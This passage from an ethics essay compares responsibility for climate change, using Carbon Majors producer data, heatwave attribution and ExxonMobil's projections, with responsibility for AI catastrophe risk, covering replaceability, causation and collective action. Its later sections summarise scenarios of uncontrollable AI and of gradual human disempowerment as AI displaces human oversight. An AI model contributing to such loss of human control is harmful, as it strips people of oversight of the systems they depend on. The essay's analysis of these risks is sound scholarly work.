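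The figures for producers are much better evidence for Kemp's view than emissions totals by country. A company's board can close a mine, and a government can refuse to license an oil field. But Europe's historical emissions came from hundreds of millions of people over two centuries, and nobody decided on the total. Adding up emissions by country produces a short list without identifying a small group of people who made the decisions.

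### Counting carbon by producer

Those figures come from the Carbon Majors database. Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute released it in 2013 with 90 producers. The think tank InfluenceMap now updates it every year, and it covers 178, including 12 that are no longer active. Carbon Majors' *Methodology* describes the calculation, which goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers find out how much oil, gas and coal each producer took out of the ground, usually from its own annual reports. They count only its share of joint ventures and leave out fuel it bought from others to refine or resell.
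2. They multiply the output by the carbon dioxide that each fuel gives off when it burns. A barrel of oil gives off about 371 kilograms and a tonne of bituminous coal about 2,439. These factors allow for the fuel that ends up in products such as plastics.
3. They add the producer's direct emissions from flaring and venting gas, leaking methane and burning some of its own gas.
4. For cement, they count only the carbon dioxide that limestone gives off as it turns into cement. The fuel that heats the kilns already appears in the totals of the companies that produced it.

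About 88% of the total comes from burning the products, as Carbon Majors explains elsewhere on its site. The database therefore mostly records emissions from other people's cars, furnaces and power stations.

A single government decision can affect a large amount of emissions. In January 2024 the Saudi government told Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, to drop a plan to expand its capacity by a million barrels a day. At 371 kilograms of carbon dioxide a barrel, that much oil would emit about 136 million tonnes a year, about as much as 34 average American coal plants.

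InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces 80% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2024 to 166 producers, and more than half of it to 32 companies. The number of companies responsible for more than half was 36 in 2023, according to InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors* (2025), and it was always above 40 between 2005 and 2013. Mergers explain part of the decline. When one company buys another, the database adds the acquired company's past emissions to the buyer's, so the number can fall without any change in production. But the biggest producers are also growing, and almost two thirds of the 32 emitted more in 2024 than in 2023.

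Irish Examiner's *Only 32 fossil fuel firms account for half of world’s CO2 emissions* counts 17 state-owned producers among the top 20. InfluenceMap itself counts 16 state-owned companies, and the 17th is presumably China's cement industry, which the database treats as a single producer although it consists of many firms. Only ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell belong to private investors. InfluenceMap gives these shares of the world's fossil fuel and cement emissions for those three and the five largest state-owned companies:

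| Producer | Owner | Share in 2024 | Share since 1750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 4.28% | 3.66% |
| Coal India | India | 3.92% | 1.71% |
| CHN Energy | China | 3.91% | 1.23% |
| National Iranian Oil Company | Iran | 3.13% | 2.25% |
| Gazprom | Russia | 2.76% | 2.33% |
| ExxonMobil | Investors | 1.58% | 2.79% |
| Chevron | Investors | 1.33% | 3.08% |
| Shell | Investors | 0.97% | 2.02% |

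Counting governments instead of companies makes the list shorter still. The 17 state-controlled producers answer to nine national governments and account for about 38% of the year's emissions. More people make the decisions than this count suggests, because several of the Chinese coal companies belong to provinces, but Beijing could presumably overrule them. There are also nine states with nuclear weapons, and Russia, China and India are on both lists.

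Historical emissions are less concentrated, with 81 producers responsible for half of the total since 1750. The largest, at 6.5%, is the Soviet Union, which no longer exists, and the next is China's coal industry between 1945 and 2004. Chevron's total includes oil that other companies pumped before Chevron bought them. A chief executive may inherit a company's duty to repair the damage, but not the blame for decisions people made before she was born. The 2024 figures are therefore a better guide to who is culpable now.

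### From an oil company to a heatwave

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended people who drive for pleasure on Sundays, partly by arguing that nobody can trace a heat wave to a particular car. Scientists can now do something similar for an oil company, because its emissions are large enough to visibly change the results of a climate model.

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, compared the actual world with one in which a single producer had emitted nothing. They ran a simple climate model more than a thousand times with everyone's emissions, then again without that producer's, to find the producer's effect on average global temperature. Using 80 simulations from more detailed models, they converted that effect into a temperature change on each region's five hottest days each year. Finally, they applied an earlier statistical estimate of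 how such heat affects economic growth. In the tropics, one extra degree on those days reduces a year's growth by more than a percentage point, while temperate regions lose much less. Callahan and Mankin assumed that growth recovers after two or three years.

They estimate that extreme heat caused by the emissions of 111 producers cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020 (90% range $12–49 trillion). Saudi Aramco's emissions account for $2.05 trillion. Chevron's account for $1.98 trillion (range $0.79–3.57 trillion), although they raised the global temperature by only about 0.025°C. South America, Africa and Southeast Asia lost the most, while the United States and Europe, where several of the biggest companies are based, lost much less.

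The uncertainty is greater for a single heatwave. Chevron's effect on Russia's economy through the 2010 heatwave could have ranged from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of nearly $8 billion. The totals also leave out floods, storms and rising seas, so they cover only part of the damage from warming. Losses rise almost in proportion to emissions, as one would expect if the harm comes from many small thresholds. Each extra percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion. This near-proportionality makes it more reasonable to divide the damage among emitters, including ordinary ones.

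In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) studied 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023. They took these from an international disaster database, leaving out 13 others that didn't suit their method. For each heatwave, they estimated how likely such heat would have been in the climate of 1850 to 1900 and how much each of 180 producers had contributed to the change since then.

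Climate change made all 213 heatwaves more likely. It made the median heatwave about 20 times more likely in the 2000s and about 200 times more likely in the 2010s. A quarter of the heatwaves became at least 10,000 times more likely, which Quilcaille and colleagues take to mean that they would have been virtually impossible without warming. The 180 producers account for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity, and the 14 largest contributed about as much as the other 166.

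The Soviet Union's emissions alone were enough to make 53 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. The emissions of Elgaugol, a Russian coal company and the smallest emitter in the study, were enough to do the same for 16.

We can't conclude that Elgaugol caused 16 heatwaves. Suppose a heatwave had a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of happening in any year before industrialisation. Making it 10,000 times more likely raises the chance to one in ten million, so we still wouldn't expect to see it. Elgaugol has emitted greenhouse gases equal to about 284 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the UN's ratio of 0.1°C for every 200 billion tonnes, these emissions have warmed the world by about a seven-thousandth of a degree. The same heatwaves also count towards many producers' figures, so the figures can't be added up.

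The disaster database also has gaps. Only nine of the 226 heatwaves it lists happened in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, so Quilcaille and colleagues have little evidence from some of the regions where Callahan and Mankin find the heaviest losses. But these gaps and the misleading multipliers don't affect the finding that the largest producers' emissions have measurably affected dangerous heat, which no single commuter's emissions have done.

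### What the companies knew

Producers are open to blame only if they could have foreseen the harm. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the temperature projections that ExxonMobil's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with observed temperatures. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the scoring method. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. The scientists also dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

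In public, the company emphasised doubt. In 2000 it ran a newspaper advertisement under the heading "Unsettled Science". ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone.

Exxon's projections were about as good as those of university and government scientists at the time, so ministers could have learned as much from the published research. But a company that spreads doubt about a danger it understands does an additional wrong by making it harder for others to protect themselves. It also gives its customers a partial excuse for continuing to buy. The leaders of AI companies have mostly done the opposite and told the public that their product might be catastrophic. This gives people a better chance to object, but leaves those leaders with less of an excuse.

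Evidence about ExxonMobil doesn't show what the managers of Coal India or Gazprom knew in the 1980s. This gap matters less for later years, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, and nobody running a large fuel company since then could reasonably plead ignorance. Callahan and Mankin calculated the losses attributable to a producer with 5% of the world's emissions from different starting dates. The losses come to $4.2 trillion counting from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977 (the year of Exxon's first successful projection) and $2.5 trillion from 1990. So even if ignorance excuses everything before 1990, about 60% of the losses remain.

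### The richest emitters

Consumption is unequal too. Sarah Schöngart and colleagues (2025), in *High-income groups disproportionately contribute to climate extremes worldwide*, removed the emissions of rich people from a climate model, much as Callahan and Mankin removed those of companies. They attributed about two thirds of the warming since 1990 to the richest 10% of the world's population and about one fifth to the richest 1%. The average member of the richest 1% contributed 20 times as much as the average person. These figures include emissions from people's investments as well as from what they consume.

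This is strong evidence that authorship is unequal but poor evidence that it is concentrated. The richest tenth contains more than 800 million people, including many office workers in rich countries who wouldn't call themselves wealthy. Even the richest 1% has about as many people as Germany, and they have no board or leader. Someone who emits 100 tonnes a year, 20 times the average, still changes the climate too little for anyone to detect.

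Wealth matters more to how far people can be excused for their emissions, since the rich could easily give up more of theirs. Some rich people are also counted in both the consumer and the producer figures. Someone who owns a large stake in an oil company can vote on how it is run, which probably gives her more influence over emissions than anything she does at home.

### Who burns the fuel

Fuel companies reply that their customers burn the fuel. ConocoPhillips' *Addressing Scope 3 emissions* stresses that the company doesn't control how others process its oil and gas, and that estimates of emissions from the use of these products involve double counting. One could attribute the same tonne of carbon dioxide to the company that pumped the oil, the airline that burned it, the passenger on the plane or the country it took off from. Quilcaille and colleagues accept that researchers can also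 attribute emissions to countries or consumers, and say that attributing them to producers doesn't rule out a broader debate about responsibility.

An ExxonMobil-backed coalition wants companies to count each unit of carbon once and pass it along with the product, according to illuminem's *Exxon-backed coalition sets out goals to fix carbon accounting*. Opponents fear that this would take pressure off the highest-emitting industries.

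Double counting is a fault in accounts that have to add up to the world's total. Carbon Majors avoids it among producers by counting only what each takes out of the ground. But blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If a man sells a gun to someone he knows is planning a murder, both are to blame, and the seller's guilt doesn't reduce the killer's.

However, the point about double counting weakens Kemp's argument. Although 32 companies produce half of the world's fossil emissions, their customers may share responsibility for that half as well as the other. Kemp can use the database to show that a few organisations are major authors of climate change, but not that ordinary people aren't authors too.

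ConocoPhillips' point about control is a weak excuse, because an oil company expects its customers to burn nearly everything it sells, and that ordinary use causes the harm. ConocoPhillips itself assumes in its calculations that most of its production ends up as fuel. A shop that sells kitchen knives, by contrast, isn't to blame for the rare stabbing, because it expects people to chop vegetables with them.

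Many producers also try to influence which alternatives their customers will have. InfluenceMap, which grades companies from A+ to F on their efforts to influence climate policy, assessed nine of the ten investor-owned producers with the highest emissions and gave none of them better than a C. ExxonMobil got a D and Chevron a D minus. The state-owned companies it assessed did no better. At the UN climate summit in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and others blocked it. States that opposed the plan control 17 of the 20 largest producers, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. Motorists can't do much about governments that block an international agreement, even if they buy smaller cars.

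Demand for fuel doesn't come only from lobbying, though. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, told a meeting at the White House that people would want his product for "many, many, many decades". He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but people would pay to heat their homes even if no oil company had ever advertised. Fossil fuels have also brought what Callahan and Mankin call "immense prosperity", which they leave out of their calculation. They argue that these benefits don't free producers from liability, just as a medicine's benefits don't free a manufacturer who fails to warn patients about side effects.

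The comparison with medicine works well against companies that misled the public, but it is less convincing against a company that sells fuel honestly to people who have no alternative. Coal India supplies a country where many people are still poor, and probably has a better justification than a company whose customers could afford to switch. In another respect, the comparison understates producers' responsibility. Patients take the medicine themselves and benefit from it, whereas many of the people heat harms most have burned very little fuel.

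### A barrel left in the ground

A producer may also argue that if it stopped, its rivals would sell the same fuel. AI developers make a similar argument. Callahan and Mankin's method can't test the producer's claim, because they remove a company's emissions and hold everything else constant, including the oil trade.

In practice, when one producer withholds a barrel of oil, the price rises very slightly. Other producers pump a little more and customers buy a little less. Let s be the percentage by which other producers raise their output when the price goes up by 1%, and let d be the percentage by which customers reduce their purchases. If the producer is a small part of the market, its rivals replace a share of the barrel equal to

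s / (s + d),

and the world burns less by the remaining share, d / (s + d). For example, if s is 0.2 and d is 0.3, rivals replace 40% of the barrel and total consumption falls by 0.6 of a barrel. Rivals would replace all of it only if customers took no notice of the price.

In 2014, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated how much Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline from Canada's oil sands to the United States, would add to global emissions. They calculated that every extra barrel of production would raise world consumption by about 0.6 of a barrel. The State Department had estimated that the pipeline would add between 1 million and 27 million tonnes of emissions a year, but hadn't allowed for its effect on world oil prices. Erickson and Lazarus thought the increase could range from almost nothing to 110 million tonnes a year, depending largely on how much of the oil would have reached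 the market without the pipeline.

The figure of 0.6 is uncertain because nobody can observe s and d directly. Both grow with time, as companies open new fields and drivers replace their cars. A cartel such as OPEC can also choose whether to fill a gap. For coal, which many countries can mine cheaply, rivals may well replace more of what one company leaves in the ground. But some historical evidence suggests that replacement is incomplete. After the Iranian revolution of 1979 disrupted supply and prices more than doubled, world oil consumption fell by about a tenth in four years, though a recession was partly responsible.

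If rivals had replaced 40% of Chevron's output, the $1.98 trillion in losses would shrink to about $1.2 trillion. This figure is very rough, because a replacement rate estimated for one more barrel may not hold for a century of production. It still suggests that an oil company can make a large difference by producing less, even in a competitive market.

A company can remove itself from next year's list of large emitters by selling its oil fields or mines, without keeping any carbon in the ground. The mining company Rio Tinto sold its last coal mines in 2018, and its coal record in the database ends that year, but the new owners kept mining them.

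### Oil companies, presidents and AI companies

Whether authorship of climate change counts as concentrated depends partly on what one measures. Fossil fuels are much closer to AI than to a world of billions of equal emitters if one counts the organisations behind most of the activity. Three companies have set every recent record for AI capability, and 32 companies produce half of the world's fossil emissions. Both groups are small, though not as small as in the case of an American nuclear strike, which one person can order.

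Each producer's power is much smaller. Aramco, the largest, accounts for about 4% of a year's emissions. If it closed and rivals replaced 40% of its output, the world would avoid about a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, preventing a two-thousandth of a degree of warming for each year it stayed shut. An American president could start a nuclear war alone, and a single AI company might create a system that nobody could stop, but no oil company can cause or prevent a climate catastrophe by itself. In Seth Baum's terms, cutting emissions remains an aggregate effort, even if 32 companies account for half of the total.

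Stopping is also harder for an oil company than for an AI company. OpenAI halted a training run in September 2026 without depriving anybody of heat or transport. If Aramco closed overnight, fuel shortages could kill people long before the climate benefited. Its leaders therefore have a good reason not to stop at once. They have much less reason to expand production, and their government has much less reason to obstruct plans for a gradual decline.

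A company responsible for a small share of climate change can still cause enormous harm. On Daniel Bressler's central estimate of deaths per tonne, one year of Aramco's emissions would cause about 370,000 deaths, or about 220,000 if rivals would have replaced 40% of the oil. Releasing an AI model would match the lower figure in expected deaths if it had about a one-in-36,000 chance of killing everyone. If the chance is one in a million, running Aramco for a year does nearly 30 times as much expected harm as releasing the model, but if it is 2%, releasing the model does about 700 times as much as running Aramco. The comparison therefore depends far more on how dangerous AI is than on whether three companies or 32 are responsible.

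## The case that AI risk has many authors too

An AI company depends on suppliers and customers as much as an oil company does. If motorists share the authorship of climate change with the firms that sell them petrol, then people who make chips, invest in AI companies or pay for chatbots may share the authorship of AI risk. Some researchers describe catastrophes that no single company would cause. Developers say the danger would be much the same without them, because somebody else would build the same models.

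### The contributors to one model

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is old now, but much is known about who contributed to it. OpenAI's technical report credits more than 200 people, including those who prepared the data, maintained the computers, ran the training and tested the result. More than 50 outside experts helped look for dangers. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and its cloud business supplied the computers. Nvidia designed the chips in them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the chips using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Subscribers then paid $20 a month to use the model.

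The American government contributed to the risk mainly by allowing companies to develop frontier AI. In October 2022 it began to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, so it evidently had some control over who could train large models, but no federal law required OpenAI to get permission to train or release GPT-4. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) traces the government's part further back, to the public research money and tax relief that helped build the technology industry of the 1990s and 2000s. People who made fortunes in that industry later funded companies such as OpenAI. Jedlička's list of those behind today's leading AI research includes the largest technology companies, banks, venture capital funds and defence agencies. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door. People choose whether to walk through, and those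 who want to can hire others to open it.

These contributors differ in how much they could have changed. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML had few serious competitors, so a refusal by any of them could have delayed frontier AI considerably. Counting them as authors adds only a few companies to the list. A single engineer was much easier to replace, but engineers had leverage as a group. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. A workforce that can get its chief executive reinstated could presumably also stop a training run it considered too dangerous, though several hundred people would have to agree.

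Whether a subscriber's share of the harm is negligible depends on how dangerous the models are. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year and one subscriber pays $240 of it, about one part in 83 million. If that year's work has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, it causes 8,000 expected deaths, and her proportional share is about a ten-thousandth of a death. That is roughly a fortieth of the harm from an average American's yearly emissions, on Daniel Bressler's estimate. If the chance is 2%, her share is nearly two deaths.

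Dividing the risk by revenue is crude because investors also fund the work, and losing one customer may not slow it in proportion. Most subscribers also know far less about the danger than the developers they pay. But anyone who condemns AI developers on the ground that the danger is as high as 2% can't consistently treat paying them as harmless.

### What individuals owe

Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, ask how far individuals are responsible for guiding AI in a good direction. They take five principles that climate ethicists use to distribute responsibility and apply them to AI:

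1. Effectiveness gives responsibility to those who can achieve most with it, which mainly means governments and large companies.
2. Equality can mean giving everyone the same responsibility, or giving it out in whatever way spreads AI's benefits and risks most evenly.
3. Desert gives more responsibility to people who create risks or possible benefits.
4. Need directs attention to those most vulnerable to AI's effects, who might bear less of the burden or get more of a say.
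5. Ability gives more responsibility to people with knowledge, money or power, and none to people who can't do anything.

Desert, the principle closest to blame, usually means in climate ethics that those who caused a problem should fix it. The catastrophe feared from AI hasn't happened, so Persson and Hedlund measure desert by the risks people are creating. By this measure, companies, governments and people who work with AI have more responsibility than most consumers. The principles of effectiveness and ability also assign them more. Principles borrowed from climate ethics therefore give ordinary people some responsibility for AI, but less than its developers.

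Persson and Hedlund also argue that responsibility has to come with influence. A club can't reasonably make its board responsible for the finances and then forbid it to decide anything about money. They conclude that giving vulnerable people more responsibility could benefit them, because others would then have to give them more say. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues contains the opposite worry, that holding the people affected by AI responsible puts accountability in the wrong place. This worry seems right about blame, because people can't have misused influence over AI that they never had, even if they ought to have some in future.

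Persson and Hedlund discuss duties such as avoiding apps that sell personal data to dubious businesses, or protesting when the police use biased AI. They deliberately leave blame aside, but note that someone who neglects a duty may later be to blame for the result. A citizen who could easily have supported sensible AI laws but never bothered may bear a little blame for a disaster those laws would have prevented. Säde Hormio's argument about citizens and climate change has much the same implication.

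### Catastrophe without a decisive act

Most warnings about AI involve a decisive moment, such as the release of a system that nobody can control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sets out an alternative that she calls the accumulative hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor.

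Her illustration is set in 2035. Fake videos are almost impossible to tell from real ones, and propagandists use them to stir up unrest. Criminals hack smart refrigerators and link them into networks to attack power grids. Small laboratories design deadlier germs, governments watch their citizens constantly, and AI-designed investments make financial markets less stable. People stop trusting the media and public institutions. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and the crises make one another worse.

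Many people contribute to this collapse, but in different ways. Whoever attacks the grids intends harm and is plainly to blame for it. A trader who uses AI to sell a confusing investment does something less serious and has no idea that it will help to end civilisation. Frontier AI also runs much of the world Kasirzadeh imagines, so its developers would be involved in nearly every part of the scenario. Their position would be rather like that of Saudi Aramco, which has contributed to many heatwaves without being the sole cause of any.

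Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs no attack at all. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.
2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than human workers, companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't.
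3. Less money goes to workers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, so people find it harder to use the state to protect their place in the economy.
5. People permanently lose control over the institutions they depend on. They may eventually be unable to afford land, energy or food.

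Nobody has to intend this outcome. Managers who resist the pressure lose their positions to people who give in to it. Kulveit and colleagues add that ensuring each AI system does what its designers want wouldn't be enough to prevent the outcome. A developer could therefore avoid every error that critics of AI companies usually fear and still contribute to it. A factory owner who replaces her staff with AI to avoid bankruptcy would have a serious reason for adding a little to a harm she doesn't want, much as a commuter does.

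Jedlička considers both scenarios unlikely to unfold as described, because they leave out resistance. In his view, they include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas in reality people would organise, and AI's spread might slow or reverse. If he is right, disempowerment is less likely, but ordinary people would be more responsible for it, since people who could have resisted have less excuse for going along. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that the pressures are very hard to resist, far more people share authorship of the disaster, but most of them have a good excuse.

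Neither scenario has a reliable probability estimate. Together they make a good case that part of AI risk lies in how millions of people use the technology, which isn't decided by a few companies. But they don't show that authorship is diffuse for the other part, the danger that one company trains a system it can't control.

### "Somebody else would have"

Developers often defend themselves by saying that AI is coming whether or not they build it. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, so he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with several others that December. Musk has since given a similar reason for taking part in the race, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*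 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Anthropic makes a related argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, where it describes its strategy as a bet that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, was less sure of himself when he left Google in 2023. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

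Hinton's excuse is about replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same thing if one person or company refrained. It implies that his work made little difference. Anthropic claims that its work makes a positive difference. A company can hold both views by saying that powerful AI will arrive at about the same time anyway but will be safer if the company is involved. It then needs evidence that its involvement makes AI safer, as well as evidence that AI is inevitable.

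The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, can have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates the work, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and push the research forward faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored how deeply the work conflicted with what George cares about. Even if the utilitarian is right about George, an AI company's case is harder to make, because George would do good by working slowly and a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to work about as fast as its rivals.

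The argument has also helped create new rivals. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 partly because of concerns about safety, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each company can say it is keeping less careful people from taking the lead, but this can't be true of the least careful company unless someone even worse is waiting to enter.

### How quickly rivals catch up

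The leading companies are close together in capability. GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities for 352 days, but Epoch AI counts 17 more models that took first place between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it 23 days later.

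The count of 17 exaggerates how often companies overtake one another. It includes OpenAI models that replaced other OpenAI models, such as o1, which replaced o1-mini, and GPT-5. Some of the gaps were also smaller than the index's margin of error. But that margin also means a company can match the leader without appearing in the count. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a difference far too small to be meaningful.

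Companies further back trail the leaders by only months. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap for open models by almost a factor of two.

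The lag can also vary by ability. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American models on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei may still have been right about hacking, because general tests don't measure it well.

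If these lags held, one company leaving would delay the frontier by weeks, and every American company leaving would delay it by months. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, accept that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

But researchers measured the lags while the leaders were still advancing, and followers rely on the leaders' work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up. One way is to copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced similar models within months, some with several times less computing power. Another way is to train a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax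 of doing this with Claude, and Epoch AI thinks the technique could reduce the computing power needed several-fold.

If the leaders stopped, followers would soon run out of new methods to copy and better answers to train on. They would have to run more experiments of their own, and experiments already account for most of an AI company's spending on computing. A lag of seven months is how long followers take to repeat something they already know can be done, and doing it first could take them much longer.

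Rivals could shorten the delay, however, by absorbing the departing company's resources. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, many of its engineers would join its rivals, and its customers and investors would follow. If governments halted all the leading companies together, those people would have fewer places to go. One company is therefore probably quite replaceable, but the leading companies as a group are much less so.

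When AI developers believe they are replaceable, their belief can also help make it true. Jedlička discusses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička applies this idea to public reactions to AI, but it fits developers too. If each company builds dangerous models only because it expects the others to, each company's decision confirms the others' expectations.

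### What one company adds

With invented numbers, it is easy to see what replaceability does to a company's share of the risk. Suppose the chance that AI causes human extinction is 10.0% if a company stays out of the race and 10.2% if it takes part. The company isn't adding 10.2%, because nearly all of that danger would exist without it. It adds

10.2% − 10.0% = 0.2 percentage points,

and with eight billion people alive this comes to

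0.002 × 8,000,000,000 = 16,000,000

expected deaths. If the company is so careful that taking part lowers the chance to 9.8%, the sign flips, and it prevents 16 million expected deaths. The same decision could be one of the worst or one of the best that anyone has ever made, depending on a difference far too small for anyone to measure.

A critic who says the company adds 0.2 points of risk and a chief executive who says it removes them are both guessing. But the chief executive is exposing other people to the risk, and he profits if he convinces himself that his company reduces it. It is reasonable to ask him for better evidence than his good intentions, such as safety methods that rivals have copied.

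The calculation also shows how complete replacement has to be before it becomes a good defence. Let g be the risk the company would add if nobody took its place, and let r be the share of it that rivals would create instead. The company then adds

g × (1 − r).

If g is one percentage point and r is 80%, the result is the same 0.2 points. A year of Saudi Aramco's emissions causes roughly 220,000 deaths after allowing for replaced supply. For the AI company's expected toll to be that low, rivals would have to replace about 99.7% of the risk. Because the total risk is so large, it is a weak defence to say that others would create most of it anyway.

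Even complete replacement might take time. If a company makes a dangerous system arrive seven weeks earlier, and the system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is about 110 million years of life. The system's benefits would also arrive seven weeks earlier, and they might be worth more than that loss. But safety researchers would have seven fewer weeks to work, so the company might make disaster more likely as well as earlier.

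### Two killers and one victim

The calculation so far covers one company at a time, which can hide most of the harm. Suppose there are three leading companies and the chance of extinction is 10.2%. If any one of them left, the risk would fall to 10.0%, but if all three left, it would fall to 2.2%. Each can truthfully say that it adds only 0.2 points, which makes 0.6 points in total, but the three together add eight. No company's account of the difference it makes includes the other 7.4 points, or about 590 million expected deaths.

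In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined two defences that people often confuse. The first is that one's own contribution is too small to matter, and the second is that somebody else would do the same thing anyway. Emitters mostly use the first and AI developers the second. Glover warned that people who offer such defences tend to overlook an act's side effects, including its influence on what others do. A leading AI company that stopped and explained why would probably influence many people, including its rivals' employees and members of parliament, whereas one motorist who stopped driving would influence hardly anyone.

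Glover also discussed what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. On this principle, an engineer should refuse to build a dangerous model even if a colleague will build an identical one the next day. Many people admire this attitude, but taken strictly, it would also forbid her to build a slightly dangerous model to prevent a much more dangerous one. Refusing in that case looks like caring more about her own innocence than about the people at risk.

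Derek Parfit offered a different answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway. If this cleared both of them, nobody would have wronged him, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that the two shooters harm the man together, and that each acts wrongly by being part of that group. He limited the group to the smallest number of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders. In the example with three companies, the group responsible for most of the risk consists of all three.

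A developer who says that someone else would build the same model usually has a weaker defence than either gunman. The second gunman did fire, whereas the rival typically hasn't yet built anything comparable. That developer is usually more like an assassin who learns that another was waiting around the corner, but who is still the only one who killed anybody. Unlike the gunmen, a developer may be trying to prevent harm, but that is a separate defence from being replaceable.

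A legal test of causation treats both situations this way. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed an early version, and Richard Wright developed it in 1985. An act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. One gunman's bullet and an unprotected victim in its path make up such a set. Without the bullet, the rest of the set wouldn't kill anyone, so the bullet is a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other gunman. A model that a rival might have built isn't an actual condition, so it doesn't belong to any such set. If a company's model caused a catastrophe, the company would be one of the causes, however close its rivals had been to building a similar model.

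The same test supports the view that AI risk has many authors, because Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's money also pass it. Even one subscription may pass. Suppose a model needed $10 billion in revenue and subscribers paid $12 billion. We could pick out a group of subscribers who together paid exactly $10 billion, and each member's payment would be necessary for the group to reach that total. So the test rules out the excuse that a company isn't a cause because it is replaceable, but it gives no reason to think that only a few people are causes. It also doesn't measure how much blame each of them deserves.

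### A trap with few people in it

AI companies would like to use another of the emitters' excuses. A person may want everyone to cut emissions and still have little reason to cut her own, since she would make the sacrifice while others carried on emitting. Scher and colleagues believe that developers who worry about catastrophe are likewise "stuck in a collective action problem". A company that stops alone loses its business and barely reduces the danger.

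The excuse is weaker for a small group. Billions of emitters can't negotiate with each other, so they need governments to do it for them, but the heads of the leading AI companies could meet in one room. Each could offer to slow down if the others did, and would lose little if they refused. Outsiders could check whether the companies kept their word, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

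Some of this began in 2026. Amodei's September essay proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators could make a slowdown easier to verify, but they wouldn't cause one by themselves. Coordinating the pace of development is the step that would release companies from the trap, and no company can do it alone.

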